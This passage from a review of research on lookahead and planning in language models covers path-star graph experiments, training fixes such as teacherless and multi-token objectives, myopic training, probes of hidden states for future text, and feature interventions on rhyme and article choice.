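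The first choice is hard to learn even by itself. As the fifth column of the table shows, the model still performed at chance when the rest of the path was removed from the answer and it had only the first choice to predict. This rules out the explanation that the first choice is easy to learn alone but the shortcut traps the model in a bad region of weights. The shortcut does harm by preventing the model from learning the first choice from the later nodes.

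### Changes to training that repair the failure

The most effective fix is to train the model to write the path backwards, as "22 9 40 12", so that each node is one lookup away from the node before it. GPT-2 Large reached at least 99.6% on every graph shape, and the smaller models also did well except on graphs with 20 arms. This shows that the networks can learn the lookup easily and that the trouble comes from the order in which the answer is written. It does not show that they can look ahead, because writing the path backwards never requires it. The model writes out the intermediate steps, as in a chain of thought. But someone has to know the right order in advance, and reversing the text would not make a novel easier to write.

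Hiding the true prefix is a better test of lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan's "teacherless" training replaces each answer node in the model's input with a dummy token, but still computes the loss against the true nodes. The model can't copy from the previous node, so it has to work out the entire path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large did this on four of the six graph shapes they tried. On a graph with five arms of five nodes, it learned the later nodes first and the node after the centre last, as expected if it were tracing back from the goal. This is lookahead in the strict sense, because the model computes nodes near the end of the path before it outputs the first choice.

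The method is unreliable, though. Mamba scored zero on every shape, and the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest one. In most failures, the models could not even fit the training data, presumably because they had no easy steps to start from. The limits also depend on training details. Yin, Ding and colleagues (*Semformer*, 2024) ran the released code with their own settings and got 99.9% from GPT-2 Large on 20 arms of five nodes, where Bachmann and Nagarajan had got zero.

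Yin and colleagues also compared several ways of making a model predict further ahead while keeping the ordinary next-token loss. Their results for GPT-2 Large, again as percentages of correct paths, include these:

| Training method | 20 arms of 5 | 30 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 10 | 5 arms of 20 | 10 arms of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
| Extra blank tokens before the answer | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
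| Next three tokens | 99.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| Unordered set of all nodes on the path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| Compressed summary of the answer (Semformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

Blank tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, made no difference. Predicting three tokens at once helped on only one graph shape. On an arm of five nodes, the third token after the centre is the node just before the goal, which the model can find with a single lookup from the goal. On longer arms, none of the three tokens is easy to find from the goal. This may explain why the method works only on short arms, but not why it failed with 30 arms of the same length.

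The methods that did best make the model predict something about the whole path. In Semformer, a second network compresses the true answer into a few vectors, and the language model learns to predict those vectors at special planning tokens before it starts to write. With GPT-2 Small, about a sixth of the size, Semformer reached at least 98% on all eight shapes tested, while predicting the unordered set did no better than chance on two of them. But Semformer did not learn a general method for finding paths. A model trained on 20 arms of ten nodes got 60.2% on 21 arms and 2.8% on 25. A model trained directly on ten arms of 40 nodes performed at chance.

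*Thinking into the Future*, by Noci and colleagues at Apple (including Bachmann), tests a related approach called latent lookahead. Before producing a token, the model runs several extra steps. At each step, it feeds the hidden vector it has just computed back in as its next input, without choosing a token. Training compares these vectors with the true tokens one, two, three and more positions ahead. Each vector can also influence those before and after it, so what the model works out about a later token can change its prediction for the next one.

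The researchers tested this on puzzles other than path-stars, using a transformer with only two layers. In one Sudoku example, the first blank cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to take the later cell into account before it writes anything. Accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku rose from 78.0% with next-token training to 93.5%, and on 9×9 Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. On ProsQA, a set of questions about which of two nodes is reachable in a graph, it rose from 80.5% to 91.8%. On mazes, it rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

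The extra steps also give the model more computation, so Noci and colleagues tested whether computation alone could explain the gains. Adding blank tokens raised accuracy on small Sudokus to 86.0% but didn't help on large ones. With 15 extra steps, the two-layer model reached 89% on the small puzzles, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer using roughly the same amount of computation got 80.0%. So training on later tokens helps beyond the extra computation it adds.

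The gains nearly vanished when the researchers added the method to existing pretrained language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo 2 went from 38.0% to 39.0% with four lookahead vectors and to 37.9% with six. Qwen 2.5 went from 46.3% to 47.0% at best. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly, leaving less for explicit training to add. They also say that these models seem to struggle to learn the new behaviour. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether ordinary pretraining teaches lookahead, and the scores don't show which is right.

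### Is the shortcut really to blame?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes what the path-star task shows. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure with two million training graphs, ten times the original number. In 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five, none of the models learned the task, but all of them learned the reversed version.

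Frydenlund showed that a transformer can do the backward trace before writing its first token, which rules out one possible explanation for the failure. He wrote programs for the task in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. Some transformer can carry out any task that has a RASP program. The simplest programs follow each arm one edge at a time, so the number of layers grows with the length of the arm. A more complicated program needs far fewer layers. Once every node has a record of the node before it, the program combines two records to find the node two steps back, then four, then eight. These programs work for networks that read the prompt in both directions. A separate program shows that a standard left-to-right language model can also do the task, but it needs extra rules because information can only move forward through the prompt. If "9 22" comes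 before "40 9" in the edge list, the model can't yet use "40 9" when it processes "9 22".

The programs prove only that suitable weights exist. To learn why training fails to find them, Frydenlund changed how the task presents the graph. Every run succeeded when the edges of each arm stayed together and in order and the goal came before the graph. This is weak evidence of lookahead, because the model can find the right node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Putting the goal first made no difference when the edges were shuffled.

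Frydenlund then looked at overfitting. With 100 labels and two arms of five nodes, there are around 10¹⁸ possible combinations of graph and goal, so the training data almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A model can therefore fit the data using accidental patterns in the labels while ignoring the goal. To prevent this, Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals. Standard language models then overfitted less, but still failed when the edges were shuffled. Some encoder-decoder models, which read the whole prompt in both directions and then write from left to right, did learn the task with teacher forcing. At best, five of 11 runs succeeded, on graphs with three arms. That success rate is low, but it shows that a model can find the solution despite teacher forcing and the shortcut.

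A year later, Frydenlund (2025) gave a stronger reply in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, training standard left-to-right models on a continuous supply of new graphs, 100 million in all, so that they could not memorise a fixed set. On the original task the models stayed at chance, even with only nine nodes. Several small changes made the task learnable. In the most revealing one, the training prompts name a random node on the arm instead of always naming the last. In the example, if the prompt names 9, the model can find 40 in one lookup, and if it names 22, the model needs two. Teacher forcing and the next-token loss stay the same, and the model can still use the shortcut of copying all the later nodes. Yet it learns to make the first choice, and can do so at test time when the prompt names only the end of the arm.

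Frydenlund concludes that the model needs to learn from easier versions of the same problem, and that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. Other successful changes fit this explanation. Training on arms of different lengths supplies short problems along with long ones. Hiding some nodes of the true prefix has a similar effect. If 40 is hidden, the model has to find 9 by a single lookup from 22, and that lookup is part of the trace it needs for the first choice. On this account, teacherless training works for the same reason. Bachmann and Nagarajan removed all the easier versions by making every graph in an experiment the same size and always placing the goal at the end of an arm. They reasonably wanted to rule out failures caused by unfamiliar sizes, but their design made the task much less like most things people learn.

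Frydenlund also claims that the task's difficulty has nothing to do with planning. In one experiment, the model had to list a pair of nodes for every arm of the graph, the one next to the centre and the one at the end, before giving its answer. It learned which nodes were next to the centre, which were at the ends, and how to sort them, but usually not which ones belonged to the same arm. Only four of 80 runs solved the task. Listing all the pairs involves no choice between arms, so Frydenlund attributes the difficulty to reconstructing a graph from shuffled edges.

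The experiment does show that choosing is not the hard part. But to choose a step because of its outcome, a model has to connect the two, and the models failed to compute that connection. It seems more accurate to say that they lacked lookahead, and that planning failed as a result.

All of Frydenlund's methods broke down as the number or length of the arms increased, and the graphs had at most five arms of 15 nodes. Naming a random node worked in only three of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original, with a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and the goal after the graph. The results refute the claim that next-token training can't learn this kind of task, but they don't show that it learns such tasks efficiently. Frydenlund notes that other researchers had similar trouble with larger graphs of more general shapes, which suggests that the star shape isn't the only cause.

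### Storing the graph in the weights

In the original task, every prompt contains a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead had the model memorise a single large graph. Some training examples give a node and ask for a neighbour, and together these cover every edge. Others give the end of an arm and ask for the path to it from the centre. The researchers kept back a quarter of the arms for testing. Training covered each edge on those arms separately, but never a path along them.

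With ordinary next-token training, transformers and Mamba reached up to 100% accuracy on the test arms of graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and paths of six to ten steps. The largest graphs have thousands of arms, so a random guess would almost never be right. The models succeeded even when trained on only the first choice of each path. GPT-2 Large had failed in that setting on graphs with two arms.

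By the reasoning behind Bachmann and Nagarajan's proposition, this should have been harder, because the paths are up to ten steps long and the model isn't rewarded for getting only some of the steps right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the result by how the model stores the graph, with each node represented as a vector. The vectors for nodes on the same arm end up close together, even for nodes that never appeared side by side in training. The model can therefore make the first choice in a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to the goal's. If the vectors were arbitrary and the model kept a separate table of edges, it would have to follow the table from the goal one step at a time, for up to ten steps.

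Two checks support this. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, so that only the table could change, the models failed at the task. When they trained a model on edges but no paths, the vectors for each arm still moved together. After further training on the first choice for some arms, that model did well on arms it had never traversed.

A score for how close each neighbour is to the goal guides the choice without any step-by-step search, much like the value function on the small map from S to G. This lookahead came from training that rewarded only local facts, which is surprising if you expect local training to produce only local knowledge. The researchers can't fully explain it. On tiny graphs, a table of edges formed within about two training steps, and the geometric arrangement took about 100, so training kept reorganising the vectors after it had already found a way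 to fit the data.

To succeed on large graphs, the models had to see each edge in both directions, and the researchers added blank tokens to make training more stable. More importantly, the method works only if the graph stays the same across prompts. In the original task, the node labelled 40 has different neighbours in every prompt, so no fixed arrangement of vectors can help.

### From graphs to stories

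Natural text lies somewhere between these two versions of the task. Much of what a writer needs in order to plan stays the same from one text to the next, such as the fact that spies sneak and accountants handle financial records. A model can store such connections in its weights, where a word and a likely outcome may end up close together, as the nodes of an arm do. The events of a new story appear only in the prompt, like the edges of a new graph. A model may know that traitors in spy stories sometimes turn out to be double agents, but it still has to work out which character in the new story could be one.

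Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate their conjecture about fiction with a plot in which two friends, Alex and Bob, want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. He then reveals that he is a double agent who was ordered to attack and lost on purpose to keep the king's trust. Alex uses Bob's information to win. The story's author must have had the revelation in mind when writing the attack. If Bachmann and Nagarajan are right, a model trained with teacher forcing would learn to explain such twists but never to set them up, however many stories it was trained on.

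They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Text differs most from the path-star task on the points where Frydenlund's results are strongest. In a path-star, each node after the first choice follows with certainty from the one before, so the shortcut removes all the loss on those nodes. In the story, however, Bob's explanation is only one of many that would fit the attack, so a model that predicts where the plot is going should still predict the explanation better than one that does not. Text also contains easier versions of the problem. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word or two, the set-up of a pun on a word a sentence away, and the attack on Alex on something several pages later. This range of distances resembles the mixture that let Frydenlund's models learn the first choice.

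Frydenlund goes further and calls the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The experiments don't support a verdict that strong, since none of them involved stories. But the methods that worked on small graphs failed on larger ones, and if practice on short dependencies doesn't carry over from five arms to ten, we can't assume that practice on puns carries over to plots. Evidence from natural-language questions is also mixed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that models have had uneven success with questions such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" when they have to combine the two facts without writing out the first. Such questions take only two steps, although the model has to recall the facts from its weights.

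When people add two numbers on paper, they start from the right, because each digit can depend on a carry from the digits after it. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carries in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer on three-digit sums and found that it learned from fewer examples with the true prefix hidden than with ordinary training, and from fewer still with the digits of the answer reversed. Ordinary training didn't fail outright on addition, whereas on the path-star it stayed at chance however long it ran. Addition seems a better guide to natural text than the path-star, because it also includes many easy cases in which nothing carries.

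## Reading future text from a model's internal states

The experiments on small tasks judge a model by its output, while other researchers look inside a trained model for information about text it has not yet written. At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To find out how far ahead these states contain information about the text, a researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the state at one position in each, and records which token came, say, three places later. The researcher then trains a probe, a much smaller model, to predict that token from the saved numbers, and tests it on new texts. Many probes are linear, which means that each candidate token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

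If the probe does better than guessing common words, the state contains information about the later token. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the model may still not use this information.

A strong probe may also compute some of the future text itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a large enough probe could compute that answer from a state that held only a copy of the prompt. A linear probe can't compute much, which is a good reason to prefer one.

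A probe's success in predicting future tokens does not by itself show that the model is planning. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes an early experiment, Future Lens, in which probes on the middle layers of GPT-J-6B predicted two or three tokens ahead. The survey concludes that the model is "actively planning ahead." But "upon a time" is easy to predict from "once" without any planning, because the phrase is fixed.

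### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave two possible explanations for why next-token training would put information about later tokens into a hidden state. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. This uses capacity that could have gone into the current prediction. In the second, breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, working out that a text is about a court case helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

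Pre-caching is possible because the loss on a later token also adjusts the model's computations at earlier positions. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j. The full gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over all pairs with j ≥ i. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 such pairs, and in only 64 of them do the loss and the weights belong to the same position. The other 2,016 terms reward a position for being useful later.

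Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training drops those 2,016 terms. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones and use the information computed there, but training no longer optimizes earlier positions to help later ones. If breadcrumbs are enough, a myopic model should do about as well as an ordinary one. The difference between their losses is called the myopia gap.

The researchers first built a task in which storing something for later should pay off. The model reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. At most positions it only has to output the current number. With probability p, however, it has to output

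sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀),

a sum over the previous ten numbers. An efficient model computes sin(10xₙ) when it reads xₙ, although this is no use at that position, and later just adds up the stored values. A model that has stored nothing must compute ten sines at once. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers in both ways and divided each loss by p to make the rows comparable:

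| p | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. The ordinary models did well even when nine out of ten stored values went unused. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from their states after the first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. So next-token training teaches a network to prepare for later tokens when the task requires it.

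The effect was small on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that predicted each token from only the one before it had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of using earlier context (1.93 out of 2.05), even though its training did not reward storing information for later tokens. They also trained a model to concentrate on the current token while a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplied the earlier states. This model's loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02.

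They then repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models and that pre-caching matters more in large ones. The evidence for the large models is weaker. Training them from scratch would have taken far more data, so the researchers started from the published models, and some of the gap may come from disrupting what those models had learned in ordinary training. Both experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, so neither could detect preparation for something a page later.

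In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in much smaller models. On simple children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well on both kinds of model, so the models could learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues may come from where each team cut the gradients. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses can still adjust the weights that select what to read from an earlier state. Rofin and colleagues block those adjustments too, which makes it harder for the model to learn how to use earlier states.

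Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching is what makes future tokens readable. They switched off individual features in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. A feature that matters mostly for later predictions is probably pre-cached. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied less on the features that mattered mostly for later predictions. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models does not come from implicit planning. However, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues as finding that Pythia models do pre-cache, and that larger ones do so more. Wu and colleagues' results support breadcrumbs in smaller models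 and pre-caching in larger ones.

The conclusion about planning goes too far, because these experiments count a computation as preparation only if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the accountant example, the model needs the noun to choose between "a" and "an", so computing "accountant" early helps even a myopic model. By Wu and colleagues' definition this is a breadcrumb, but backward planning requires it. By contrast, the model computes the stored sines purely for later use, but it doesn't choose any earlier output to suit them.

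### How far ahead, and how many branches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, distrust probes because the score depends on the strength of the probe and the difficulty of the target. They use mutual information instead, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Hidden states are too large for this to be practical, so they first train a network to compress each block of states into a single code from a fixed list. For two such codes, A and B, they count how often each pair of values occurs together and compute

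I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Suppose each code has two equally common values. The mutual information is ln 2 (about 0.69) if the codes always match, 0.13 if they match three times out of four, and zero if they are unrelated. The researchers divide each result by the largest one in the same comparison, so the figures show how information changes with distance but not its absolute amount.

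One code summarises everything the model computes while reading the prompt, apart from the last layer. The other summarises the last-layer state from which the model chooses a particular later token. In an artificial language with grammar rules, the information the first code carried about the second fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. On a path-finding task it did not fall steadily. With paths of four nodes, the prompt states carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The second is next to the goal, so this is the expected result if the model traces the path backwards, as the path-star task also requires. How far ahead a model looks therefore depends on the task.

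Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common between the decoy and the correct paths. This let the researchers ask whether a model that chose one correct path also represented the other. They divided the information that the prompt states carried about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy:

| Path length | Training | Unused path ÷ decoy | Correct paths |
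|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means that the model's states distinguish the unused path from the decoy, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call branch awareness. This does not show that the model weighs one option against another, since a model tracing back from the goal would reach both correct paths even if it never compared them. The researchers did not test whether altering the codes changed the chosen path.

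Training to predict several tokens at once helped on the longer paths but not on the shorter ones, and in the artificial language it made the information fade only slightly more slowly. Overall, there was no consistent difference between next-token and multi-token training. *LightMTP* (2026) reports a clearer effect from pretraining on ordinary text. At the scale of its models, multi-token training generally made tokens two or more places ahead easier for a linear probe to read, but made the same states worse at predicting the next token.

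### Reading a whole response from the prompt

A few tokens of lookahead would not be enough to plan a story. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to read features of a complete answer before the model had written any of it. They gave models a prompt, saved the hidden states and let the models respond. Small probes then had to predict six things from the saved states:

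- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

For the animals, the model had to continue a first sentence such as "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and introduce a new animal. From that sentence, it wrote about a chatty parrot. The probes did better than chance on all six features, in both base and chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also worked to some extent on datasets they had not been trained on. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

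Dong and colleagues describe this as planning. They also followed two of the features through the response and found that the probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. They suggest that the model sketches the response, then works locally, then brings everything together. But the probes were trained on prompt states, so they may have done worse in the middle because they fit those states less well.

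A larger problem is that these features may be predictable from the prompt alone. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a person could often guess how many steps a mathematics problem needs. The probe may be detecting the type of prompt, which in turn predicts the feature. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes with random guessing, which does not test this. They point out that some features become readable only in the later layers, so the model must have computed something beyond the individual words. But that could be a better understanding of the prompt rather than a decision about the response. They leave open whether the representations affect what the model writes.

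Hanna and Ameisen checked this for the animals. Their probe on Llama-3 8B scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced every hidden state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other. If those states had determined the animal, it should have changed to match. It changed to match less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. The model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so the test doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the words before the animal were usually generic. One continuation mentions "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

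### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, used a different method to recover whole paragraphs. They took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the paragraph that the model wrote next. In one version, they copied the states into a second run of the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it continue. In the other, a linear map turned the states into a summary vector, and a separate system turned the vector into text. They compared the results with the real paragraph, using a similarity score in which 1 is a perfect match:

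| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Hidden states mapped to a summary vector | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The states at the break thus helped about as much as seeing the first five tokens. They captured the topic better than the details. With the summary vector, 76% of reconstructions were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with supporting facts. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt did even worse, although it often identified the general subject.

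Pochinkov and colleagues define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about content at that scale, which is a much weaker requirement than Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. The objection about prompts also applies here, because the prompts asked for documents with a given title and a short list of topics, so the next topic was often already in the text. A model that has finished one topic can retrieve the next from the list, and its hidden state can then contain that topic without the model having planned a paragraph. This fits the timing they found in Gemma 2 9B. Across 20 pairs of topics, text generated from the hidden states had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers call this "relatively myopic". The task may also not require more planning than this, since a paragraph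 about blockchain doesn't need to prepare for one about Mayan architecture.

### Comparing states with the text itself

Researchers can address this objection by comparing the probe with a predictor that sees only the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this for events in stories, using four models from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In all four, hidden states predicted features of the next event better than either of two text-based predictors, with gains of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For events two or more steps ahead, they did not reliably beat both predictors. The hidden states may still have contained some information about later events, but no more than these predictors could extract from the text.

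*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison for answers to questions. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about three percentage points at most. They improved predictions of whether a model would decline to answer or invent something by 7.4 points over a predictor based on the words of the question. This larger gain is better evidence that the state contains a decision by the model, but the decision may not be about text far ahead, because a refusal usually shows in the first few words.

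### Larger models and longer tasks

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, probed open models of up to 70 billion parameters for future tokens. On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a predictor based only on token frequency, at every layer of the three models examined. Each probe had to choose among tens of thousands of tokens but was trained on only 1,000 passages, so a better probe might have found a signal. Still, the result gives no sign that size alone makes distant tokens easy to read in ordinary text.

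A model's internal states can also come to hold more information about future text as the model writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen models while they generated random samples. The states predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones. As more of the model's own output accumulated, the states could predict more of the variation in future tokens, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen. The paper describes the models as increasingly following a plan that they infer from their own output. A model that has fallen into a regular pattern, such as the sequence of even numbers, would give the same result.

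Probes can predict slightly further ahead in tasks where the model takes actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The best probe got the next move right 66% of the time, all of the next five 7.3% of the time and all of the next seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing, with a 25% chance of getting each move right, would get seven in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that often repeats a move would be easier to predict than this baseline assumes, so the probe's advantage over chance is partly an artefact of the baseline.

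States from before the model wrote out its reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, while states from afterwards were better for sequences of up to four. The paper suggests that reasoning shifts the information in the states from the overall route toward the next action. If so, a probe at one point could miss a plan the model had at another.

Structured text can also make a distant word readable in models where ordinary text does not. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme, about eight tokens away, from the largest model in each of three families. But replacing the state at the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of these models.

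## Changing a planned word inside a model

Swapping hidden states between story prompts seldom changed the animal. But the same kind of test has given positive results for grammar and rhyme, where a researcher can tell in advance which later word matters and roughly where it will appear.

### Features, transcoders and steering

To change what a model represents about one word, a researcher first has to find that representation. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate an MLP using a much larger set of units, called features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input. The transcoders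 that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as accountants or the end of a line of verse. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

The transcoder's output is a constant plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over all features, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is a fixed vector. Changing the activation to zᵢ′ therefore means adding

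(zᵢ′ − zᵢ) dᵢ

to the output of the real MLP and letting the rest of the model run. If an "accountant" feature has an activation of 3, setting it to zero subtracts 3d, and multiplying it by five adds 12d.

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction, and it doesn't require a transcoder. A researcher can average the hidden states for many lines that end in a rhyme for "pain", subtract the average for lines that end in a rhyme for "sick", and add the difference to the hidden state while the model writes. A third method, activation patching, replaces a whole hidden state with one from a run on a different text.

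All three methods give stronger evidence than a probe, which can detect information that the model never uses. If changing a state at a line break changes a word eight tokens later, that state can influence the word, but it is harder to show that it normally does. Removing a representation tests whether the model was relying on it, but inserting one tests only whether the model responds to it, and a strong insertion may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

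### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known result of this kind. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

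The model did much of the work of selecting a rhyme at the newline token, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn fed features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, selecting a word that fitted both the sound and the sense only when it reached the end of the line.

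They then changed the features at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, which made "green" a likely ending. They tried this second intervention at each token in turn, and it had an effect only at the newline.

The words in between changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features activated a group of features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". A comparison ends more naturally with a starving rabbit than with a habit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced connecting words that suited "habit". The same representation therefore affected both the final word and the words leading to it, which meets the forward and backward conditions for latent planning.

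Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line ended in "gentle light" and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a sensible line leading to the new word. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a meaning as well as a particular word.

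It is less clear how often the model does this when researchers do not intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model does not always plan. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The carrot couplet shows that the mechanism exists in one model, but not how common it is.

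Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, another Anthropic team, later repeated the test on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd outputs, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This supports the earlier result with a different method, though the couplet had been public since the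 2025 paper and the newer model may have seen it in training.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied how latent planning changes with model size in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their main task used 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each preceded by one completed example. The expected answer needed "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

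Every model predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always predicted "a", even when the noun required "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on "an", but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right.

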